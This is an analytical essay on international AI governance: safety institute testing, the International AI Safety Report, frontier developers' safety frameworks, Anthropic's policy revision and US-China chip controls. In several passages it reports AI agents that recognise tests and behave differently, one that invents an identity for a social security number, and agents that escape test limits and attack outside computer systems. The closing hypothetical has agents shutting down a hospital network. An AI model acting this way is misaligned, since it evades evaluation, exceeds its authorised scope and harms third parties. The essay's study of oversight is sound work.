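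Some agents also recognised that the test was a simulation. One model applied for a social security number under an invented identity, then wrote that such simulations should be used responsibly. A test is less informative if a model recognises it and behaves differently, and the institutes concluded that they needed more realistic tools.

Singapore and South Korea then ran their own test, which they describe in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). The test used 12 routine office tasks and no attacker, because the earlier exercise had shown that agents can mishandle sensitive data even when nobody is trying to steal it.

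The American institute helped lead the first exercise but is not among the participants in the second or third. The United States has not abandoned the work altogether, however. The network completed its first guidance on good practice in 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as building mainly on a publication by NIST, the American standards agency.

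The guidance covers how evaluators should choose tests, make results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. It resembles the technical standards that Krasner doubted were regimes, since evaluators benefit from using the same methods whatever they think of the risks. It would be more like a regime if governments attached duties to the results, for instance by agreeing that a developer must not release a model that fails.

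### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley Park also asked for a common account of the science. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the resulting *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition came out in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The British government commissioned it, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, and officials at the UK AI Security Institute help run its secretariat.

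About 30 people wrote the report, and more than 100 experts contributed in all. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated members of an advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback. The writers had the final say over the content and made no policy recommendations. China has a nominee on the panel, but the United States does not. *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, a newsletter by equitablefutures (2026), reported that the American government had refused to back the report, though its reasons are unclear. Researchers at American universities still helped write it, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it.

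The report treats several points as well established. AI systems had continued to improve, especially in mathematics, programming and working without supervision, although they still failed at some simple tasks. Criminals were using them for scams and blackmail, and companies' own security analyses showed that hackers, some with links to governments, were using them too. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

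The report is much less certain about the size of these problems and what comes next. Harm from AI-generated content is well documented, for example, but little systematic data exists on how common or serious it is. The report says progress could plausibly slow down before 2030, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically, perhaps because AI speeds up AI research. It also warns that testing before release has become less reliable, because more models can now tell a test from real use.

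This uncertainty leaves governments with what the International AI Safety Report calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may lock in measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, the harm may come first. Governments that already favour or oppose regulation can cite the same pages to support their position.

### Can experts create a regime?

Krasner counted knowledge among the causes of regimes and used quarantine rules as his example. The political scientist Peter Haas later argued that governments turn to specialists when they face a technical problem they do not understand, and that a network of specialists who agree can change what governments believe is in their interest.

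Haas called such a network an epistemic community. Its members share values, beliefs about the causes of a problem, standards for judging evidence and a policy they want governments to adopt. In his study of Mediterranean pollution, scientists in such a community gained influence inside the coastal governments and steered them towards stronger and more similar controls.

The members of the institutes' network already work for governments, which is an important advantage. They are also developing shared standards of evidence. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists points on which members agree, including that evaluators should state their aims in advance, publish enough detail for others to repeat the work and report how uncertain their results are.

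There is less agreement about causes. Members and companies left open whether an evaluation should start from a risk model, an account of how the ability being tested could lead to real harm. Without one, evaluators can agree that a model scored 80 on a test and still disagree about whether that score is worrying. The scientists who traced cholera to a microbe could tell governments which ships to hold in port, but evaluators cannot yet give such precise advice about most AI models.

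Neither group promotes a common policy, and the report's writers deliberately avoid it. Bengio said that progress in AI was still outrunning progress in managing its risks, and that it was up to policymakers to act, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*. This restraint has probably helped the report, because governments as far apart as China and Ukraine can nominate advisers to it without accepting any particular regulation. But it also means that the experts have given up promoting a common policy, which is the part of Haas's description that does most to turn knowledge into rules.

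The summit texts suggest that the report's influence on governments has so far been small and has not grown. In Seoul, leaders said they intended to use it to "guide and align" their policies where appropriate, and ministers welcomed an interim version. The Paris statement does not mention it, although the first full edition had come out the month before. The British AI minister wrote in his foreword to the second edition that the New Delhi summit would showcase the report, but the New Delhi declaration does not mention it either.

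## Safety commitments by frontier AI developers

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities. Ministers there also planned to propose thresholds, but then let the plan lapse. The companies' promise is a good test of whether AI developers can form a regime among themselves.

Krasner's definition allows companies to form a regime, although Strange criticised regime theory as centred on states. The oil cartel Keohane describes is a precedent, but the oil companies had an easier task because limiting competition kept their profits up. An AI developer that holds back a dangerous model bears the cost of the delay, while most of the benefit goes to the public and some goes to any rival that carries on.

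### What the companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the first 16 signatories. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

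*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents, commits each company to assess the risks of its most capable models before releasing them and, where appropriate, during training. Each company also agrees to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless it reduces them, and to explain which safeguards will keep its models below those thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can keep the risks below the thresholds. Each company had to publish a framework covering these commitments before the Paris summit of February 2025.

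In Krasner's terms, the commitments contain a norm (developers should keep severe risks within tolerable limits) and at least one clear rule (the deadline for publishing). They lack a joint decision-making procedure. Each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them, whereas partners in the missile regime share a control list. Governments may advise on the thresholds "as appropriate". Yi Zeng, a Chinese researcher whose comments the British government published with the announcement, said that the thresholds needed to be "interoperable", but the commitments do not require this.

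The text also contains an escape clause. Because the science is changing, the companies' approaches "may evolve", provided that they explain the changes publicly. The clause covers all eight numbered paragraphs, including the one with the promise not to develop or deploy. A company can therefore revise even that promise and still claim to have followed the commitments as written.

Companies that signed the same commitments did not necessarily fear the same dangers. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, said he was encouraged by the industry's growing attention to misinformation, data security and bias, none of which was the main subject of the commitments. By contrast, Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt models that pose extreme risks. He called the commitments a step towards "an international governance regime", but added that regulation would have to accompany them.

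There was already reason to doubt such promises. Four developers had agreed around the time of the Bletchley summit to let governments test models before release. But Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of them had still not given the British institute this access.

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had already published policies containing the main elements of the Seoul commitments. It also reported that all three policies set conditions for halting development if safeguards proved inadequate. The commitments therefore cannot explain why these three companies had such policies, and any effect they had should show mainly at the other companies.

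### How the frameworks compare

The Seoul commitments have had some visible effect. By late 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, up from three before the commitments. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared all twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, written for SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. A European code of practice and a Californian law now also call for such frameworks, so companies may have published the later ones as much because of regulation as because of the Seoul commitments.

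Six signatories had published nothing: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and three Chinese companies, 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu. Two other important Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had not signed. A substantial minority of signatories had therefore not complied with the one rule that outsiders could easily check, and no Chinese developer had complied with it.

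The frameworks of three American developers show how differently companies filled in the same outline.

| Company | Example of a threshold | Who decides | Effect of rivals' conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A model that can fully automate entry-level AI research | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | The company might lower its required safeguards if rivals lacked equivalent ones |
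| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | A model that substantially accelerates AI research compared with historical rates | An "appropriate governance function" | The company may justify a release by the small risk it adds to that from competitors |
| Meta | A model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, such as an automated attack on a well-defended corporate network | A leadership team | The threshold does not apply if other models already enable the same attack |

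Most companies monitor two to four kinds of danger, usually from among cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Cohere explicitly excludes loss of control, arguing that research on it is too immature. Companies seldom say how much risk they would accept, even when they agree on the danger. Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance, because outsiders cannot tell from words such as "severe" when a company has exceeded it. Google DeepMind's definitions became vaguer in 2025. The previous version gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI research as an example of dangerous acceleration, and the new one gives no number.

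The companies are most precise about safeguards against the theft of their models, where they can borrow from ordinary cybersecurity. They say less about preventing misuse by customers and least about keeping control of a model that pursues its own goals. On loss of control, the median score was 6 percent, and the frameworks mostly describe research the companies hope to do.

Safety decisions rest mainly with people who are also responsible for the company's commercial success. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to executives, who make the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The board can reverse that decision. Naver's board makes the final decision, and G42 has a committee of senior risk and legal officers. Rival companies have no say in these decisions, so one firm's decision does not commit another.

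The clauses about rivals do link companies, but in a way that can lower standards. If one developer releases a model that gives amateurs real help with a cyberattack, a second developer's equally capable model no longer does anything unique, so a threshold like Meta's would not stop its release. A third developer would then measure its own model against the first two. All three would have followed their frameworks, but the public would face more risk than before.

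The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, defends some flexibility, arguing that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage while others continue development. That is a real problem, but relaxing safeguards is a poor way to punish a careless rival. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat to stop cooperating deters cheating because the cheater would lose the benefits of cooperation. When a careful company relaxes its safeguards, the careless one loses at most its commercial lead, and much of the harm falls on people outside the industry.

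### Two attempts to keep score

The first large test of whether companies keep such promises covered an earlier set of eight voluntary commitments, which 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024 on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers independently scored every company on each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76 percent of the scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

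Companies satisfied 53 percent of the indicators on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple, which had signed a year later than most, scored lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. The seven companies that signed in the first round averaged 69 percent, compared with about 45 percent for the eight that signed in the second.

Companies seem to have done best on the indicators where compliance also helped them sell their products. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the standard for sharing non-public information with the government, and 11 companies gave no evidence that they protected their models' weights, the numerical values that a thief would need to copy a model.

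This conclusion needs some caution. A company may keep quiet about its security because it takes security seriously, and it had not promised to publish most of this information. Some high scores also meant little, since companies that make no audio or images received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. Wang and colleagues also had to decide for themselves what promises such as "protecting children" required. Above all, Krasner's definition of regime behaviour depends on what a company would have done without the commitments, and the scores do not show this. The researchers recommend that companies report this themselves within six months of making a promise.

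Stelling and colleagues instead assessed the quality of the frameworks as documents, and gave them low scores. They rated each framework from 0 to 100 percent on 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher made the first assessment of each part, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

| Company | Overall score |
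|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft; Amazon | 18% each |
| xAI; NVIDIA | 16% each |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods, so a low score partly reflects the youth of the AI industry. A fairer benchmark is the best current practice among AI companies. A company that adopted the best provision from the twelve frameworks for each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median of 18 percent. The gap is widest in corporate governance, although companies could copy measures such as risk committees and internal audits from banks.

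The scores measure companies' written commitments, which can go beyond what the companies actually do. Stelling and colleagues suggest that smaller developers may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. A company also receives credit for having a threshold even if it is far too high. G42's third place warrants particular caution because SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as the study discloses.

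xAI shows how easily a promise can slip. In July 2025 it released its model Grok 4 without the document of test results that its framework had led people to expect. The draft framework had also contained specific thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final version, published that August, no longer contained them, and in several places "would" had become "may". The company may have had good technical reasons, but it did not publish any. Kratochwil and Ruggie would look for an excuse or a reproach after such a departure.

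California's law adds a penalty of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation is not yet clear. The penalty may encourage companies to follow their frameworks, but it also gives them a reason to make weaker commitments.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy linked levels of capability to levels of protection. For example, if a model became able to help make biological weapons, the company had to introduce stronger measures against misuse and theft. If it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, it would pause development and deployment, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI.

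The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed this promise. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, for a model that could help an expert team develop new biological weapons, Anthropic undertakes to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses. It recommends that the industry go further, with safeguards strong enough to make even well-funded attackers unlikely to succeed, but says it cannot commit to this alone.

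Its main reason is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do. If a careful company stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post about the change. The company had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, rivals and governments would be persuaded to act, but the thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. But these results were not enough to show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned against regulation. Anthropic added that a single company might be unable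 to provide the strongest protections, citing a RAND report which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

The company says it could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to always meet them, but that doing so would have defeated the policy's purpose. It also cites successes of the old policy. The policy led the company to develop filters that block dangerous biological and chemical content, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first version.

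The collective action argument has force, since one company's pause does little good if an equally dangerous model appears elsewhere a month later. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none will pause. The argument also depends on Anthropic doing more good by staying at the frontier than harm by adding to the race, and people who doubt this have less reason to accept the revision. Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it fears had not yet arisen when it gave up the promise.

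The change was also less abrupt than Anthropic's account suggests. The company writes that its previous policy applied regardless of what other developers did, but Stelling and colleagues point out that the May 2025 version already allowed it to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. The old policy required a pause unless rivals' behaviour justified an exception, while the new one normally lets the company proceed, though rivals' behaviour can require it to wait.

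### A changed rule or an abandoned norm?

An appendix to the new policy sets out when Anthropic would still delay a model. The strictest conditions apply to "highly capable" models, which can dramatically accelerate AI research. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of all competitors, it will delay such a model until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until it can match their standard. If one competitor finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it but need not delay.

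Suppose that Anthropic and three rivals all have highly capable models, and that two of the rivals have excellent safeguards but the third has poor ones. Neither of Anthropic's duties to delay applies, because it is not in the lead and not all of its competitors are safe. The least careful company can therefore release the others from restraint. Even if all three rivals were careful, Anthropic would need strong evidence of this, and the frameworks rarely contain enough detail to provide it.

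Anthropic's revision can be read as a change within the regime, in Krasner's terms, because the company still accepts a duty to limit catastrophic risk and has only changed the rule about how. It published its reasons, as the Seoul commitments require. Under new rules, it must also publish a report on its models' overall risk every three to six months, and in some cases outside experts must review the report. Stelling and colleagues contrast this openness with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind.

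The case for a change of norm is stronger. Under the Seoul text, a company should not develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot keep below its thresholds, with no exception for a race between developers. Anthropic now accepts that duty only under certain conditions. Making the promise depend on what other developers do changes the kind of obligation the company has to the public. The company has therefore abandoned one norm, but it has kept the broader norm that developers should study and disclose severe risks. This weakens the arrangement as a whole, because an important member's policy no longer fits the text and the other signatories have not agreed to a new one.

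A conditional promise to pause could be a better foundation for a regime than an unconditional one. Krasner's regimes rest on reciprocity, and a company that would pause regardless of what others do does not need a regime. But reciprocity in his sense requires trust, whereas Anthropic asks for strong evidence that its competitors are already safe. If every developer waited for such evidence, none would act first.

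Later revisions are mixed. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause even when its *Responsible Scaling Policy* did not require it. In the July 2026 version, the company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. That version also requires the board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to approve any decision that relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous too. This requirement makes the argument harder to use casually, although both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance.

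The same version narrows the definition of a highly capable model. A model would not cross the threshold if AI tools did much of the research but overall progress stayed constant because other sources of progress were declining. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which has proved difficult to define. The duties to delay may therefore begin later than readers of the February text would have expected.

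Anthropic's treatment of its own lapses is more favourable evidence. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had failed to meet the full letter of its policy in several ways. For example, it had finished one set of tests three days late, and some tests had not used basic methods of drawing out a model's full ability. By disclosing and explaining these failures, the company treated the rules as valid. But it also concluded that it needed more flexible rules, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Self-imposed rules often weaken this way, because the company that breaks a rule also decides whether it was too strict.

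### The pauses and pledges of 2026

Within months of Anthropic's revision, some developers paused parts of their AI training. In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their AI agents had escaped the limits of tests and attacked or probed outside computer systems. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

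In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause in work on its most capable models and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

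These are real losses, and they show that a leading developer can stop for a time without waiting for its rivals. Stopping also fits the promise made in Seoul to hold back a model that the company cannot make safe. But a company whose agents break into other people's computers has good reasons to stop them anyway. It risks lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of customers, and it may lose control of its own systems. Such a pause is poor evidence of reciprocity, because the company would probably have paused even if it expected every rival to continue. The first pause was also short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted the large training run.

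The pledges made that September come closer to regime behaviour. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he called on developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the general aim and promised to match the pledge on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the essay but did not make the same pledge in the post that ANI quoted.

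Altman's response is the clearest case of one developer tying its conduct to another's. It resembles the matching clause in Anthropic's policy, and it came before any law required it. Evaluators inside a company could also provide the monitoring that the frameworks lack, since they might see breaches that outsiders would miss. In the prisoner's dilemma calculation, a higher chance of detection made restraint worthwhile for less patient players. How much evaluators raise that chance depends on whether they can see unreleased models and publish their findings without the company's approval.

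A less flattering explanation is that, after a summer of bad publicity, a company that refused to match its rival's pledge would have looked careless, and letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down. Anthropic's unconditional commitment covered only access for evaluators. The second step, coordinating the pace, would require each company to give up an advantage and trust the others to do the same, and agreement on it was only in principle. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole did not have to slow down.

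On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with President Trump. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). These are largely the same measures that Stelling and colleagues had found missing from most frameworks. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. It covers how each company governs itself, and a company could appoint an auditor and a committee without slowing the training of its next model.

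The pauses had immediate effects, while the promises about evaluators and auditors concerned future conduct. Trump had said that he would name someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. The signatories are all American. If the accord slowed them down, they would still have to decide how long to wait while Chinese developers continued to train new models.

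## The United States and China: chip controls and talks on AI incidents

American developers would find it easier to slow down if they could count on Chinese developers to do the same. The companies can't arrange this between themselves because both governments treat advanced AI as a matter of national security, an area where regimes are rare.

Jervis (1982), in *Security regimes*, explains why security regimes are hard to form. Many security problems are competitive, since weapons that make one state feel safe can frighten its neighbour. Mistakes are also more dangerous than in trade, because a government that misjudges a partner over arms may lose a war rather than some exports. Governments also find it hard to tell how much security they have or need. Jervis found at least one working security regime, the Concert of Europe, in which the great powers restrained themselves after the defeat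 of Napoleon because each expected the others to do the same. He did not count relations between the United States and the Soviet Union as a regime, because he thought the rules they followed simply reflected their power and interests.

Advanced AI has the same features. A model that finds flaws in software can help a government protect its own networks or break into someone else's. A government that stopped training while its rival continued in secret might never catch up, and nobody knows how large the rival's lead would have to be for that to happen.

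Jervis thought a security regime could form only under demanding conditions. The great powers must prefer a regulated order to one in which each acts alone, and each must believe that the others share this preference. None can believe that expansion is the best way to gain security. They must also see war and unregulated competition as damaging.

### Jervis's conditions applied to AI

The United States and China both want some order in AI, but they disagree about what kind. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. China wants the United Nations to have the central role and has proposed a world AI organisation. President Trump,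 however, says the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The two positions overlap only on modest measures such as warnings and the exchange of testing methods.

There is less evidence that either government trusts the other's intentions. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary and Washington's lead negotiator in the talks, said on 10 November that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the United States tightened its chip controls. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that Washington talks about safety to protect its lead in AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from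 US-China AI safety talks*, thought that Trump's confidence in that lead made him more willing to approve talks. If Chan is right, that willingness may not last should China catch up.

AI most clearly fails Jervis's condition about expansion. He had territory and arms in mind, and the nearest equivalent in AI is a lead in capability. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China is building its own chip industry, and an Atlantic Council researcher told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to help it act faster than its adversaries.

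A lead in AI differs from a conquest because one country can improve its models without taking anything from another. But the chip controls are meant to slow China down, so the United States values the gap between the two countries in itself. In the prisoner's dilemma calculation, restraint was very hard to sustain between rivals who cared only about that gap.

Both governments seem to see accidents as damaging. The subjects Bessent has mentioned for the talks include AI agents that nobody can control, and cyber and biological weapons in the hands of non-state groups. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, but Washington and Beijing are planning theirs before any comparable crisis over AI. Yet Trump calls the technology "almost completely good", and the Atlantic Council researcher said there were still too few concrete scenarios showing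 how an AI error could start or prolong a war. The two governments fear accidents more than they fear the race. On Jervis's account, they should therefore cooperate somewhat on accidents and very little on the pace of development, which fits their conduct so far.

### Eight American decisions on chips

AI developers train their most capable models on thousands of specialised chips, and the leading ones come from the American company Nvidia. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most advanced of these chips, and the tools for making them, to China. Nvidia responded with slightly weaker chips that fell outside the limits, and a year later the department changed the limits to cover them. The department's export control agency, BIS, said the 2022 and 2023 rules restricted China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage".

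American policy has since changed direction several times.

| Date | American decision | China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Requires licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Extends the limits to chips that Nvidia had redesigned for China | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Issues the "diffusion rule", which sorts all countries into three tiers and limits exports to most of them | Tighter, through other countries |
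| April 2025 | Stops sales of the H20, another Nvidia chip designed for China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Announces that it will not enforce the diffusion rule | Looser, through other countries |
| July–August 2025 | Allows H20 sales again, in return for 15 percent of the revenue | Looser |
| December 2025 | Agrees to sales of the much faster H200, in return for 25 percent | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres | Tighter |

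The decision of November 2026 dealt with a gap in the earlier rules. A Chinese company can use chips without importing them by renting them in a Malaysian data centre and sending instructions over the internet. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

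According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the new rule requires a supplier to have a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company headquartered in China. This measure combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Twelve million units is about 760 H200 chips, based on the H200's published specifications. Linked data centres count as one, so a customer cannot avoid the limit by renting 500 chips at each of two connected sites. Chips already installed may also need authorisation if the data centre later takes on such a customer.

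The US government will presume that a supplier knew of a prohibited use if a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Suppliers also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of smuggling. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this licence requirement but must file monthly reports.

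### Suppliers' regime or American policy?

Like the missile controls, the chip controls could in principle form a regime among suppliers. Such a regime does not require its target's agreement, so China's objections do not rule one out.

The best evidence for a regime comes from controls on chipmaking machines, many of which are made in Japan and the Netherlands. In 2023 both governments began requiring licences to export advanced chipmaking equipment. Neither named China in its rules, and the two governments and the United States published no common text or list. Japan and the Netherlands may have shared the American belief that advanced chips would strengthen China's army, but they were also under American pressure. The United States claims authority over many foreign products made with American technology, and BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended this claim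 to more chipmaking equipment. The United States exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls. A government that expects the United States to regulate its companies anyway has a good reason to write the rules itself, so this arrangement has something in common with an imposed regime.

The United States decides its chip controls alone. It spent more than two years asking its partners to amend the missile rules on drones before it reinterpreted them, but no other government had a say in the limits on the H20 or the H200. The five countries subject to the new licences did not write the licensing rule, which treats American companies on their territory better than local ones.

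One could argue that the reversals matter less than they seem to, because two administrations have followed the same principle of keeping the best chips from China and allowing it weaker ones, even as the technology has advanced. Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could get under licence. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, Trump suggested in a Fox News interview that China might be able to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

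However, that principle does not explain the payments. If the H200 would strengthen the Chinese army, paying the US Treasury a quarter of the price would not change that. The payments suggest that the American government weighs security against revenue and bargaining advantage, and changes the export limit when the balance changes. Krasner's definition excludes arrangements that shift in this way.

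The reversals also depend on which part of the American government has the most influence. The November rule followed reports that the Commerce Department had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Katten reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although BIS issued it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

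The chip controls are therefore best described as unilateral American policy, with a small and partly imposed arrangement among suppliers of chipmaking machines. They would look more like a regime if Japan or the Netherlands publicly objected that selling the H200 to China broke a common standard, or if the three governments agreed on a list of controlled items that none of them could change alone.

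China and the United States have also limited their retaliation against each other, but only for fixed periods. China has suspended a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and other manufacturers need, and the wider trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Beijing threatened countermeasures against the November rule. Because both sides must keep renewing the truce, it is fragile and counts as an agreement in Krasner's sense.

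### Human control of weapons

The two governments have twice agreed that humans should control military decisions. In Lima in November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the point in their written accounts of the meeting.

The Lima statement contains a clear norm but no rules. The leaders did not say, for example, whether a government may let an AI system recommend a nuclear strike if an officer has two minutes to approve it. Neither government had shown any wish to let a machine launch its missiles, so the promise probably didn't require either to give anything up. Krasner would count keeping it as regime behaviour only if one of them came to see an advantage in automation and still kept the promise.

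Trump and Xi apparently went further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. In the same interview he gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The broader version would cover an automatic gun that shoots down an incoming missile, while the narrower one would not cover most such weapons.

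VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. In its account, China promised in general terms to cooperate more on AI. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Lima statement is narrower but firmer, because each government can quote the other's published words.

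### The incident channel and the dialogue

The agreements of September 2026 are more practical. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Washington to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to hold a "China-US AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House described the same two measures but called the second the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed to use its term. The Chinese ministry continued to write "AI". The disagreement over the name is minor, but it shows that the two governments did not settle on a common text even for a short joint announcement.

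The channel is supposed to help the two governments keep serious incidents from escalating. In its statement, the White House did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

Suppose an American company is testing a group of AI agents, and the agents break out and shut down a hospital network in Shanghai. The company has to notice this and tell its own government. The government has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report, and an official has to contact a counterpart in Beijing who can act on the message. Finally, the Americans have to persuade the Chinese that nobody in Washington ordered an attack.

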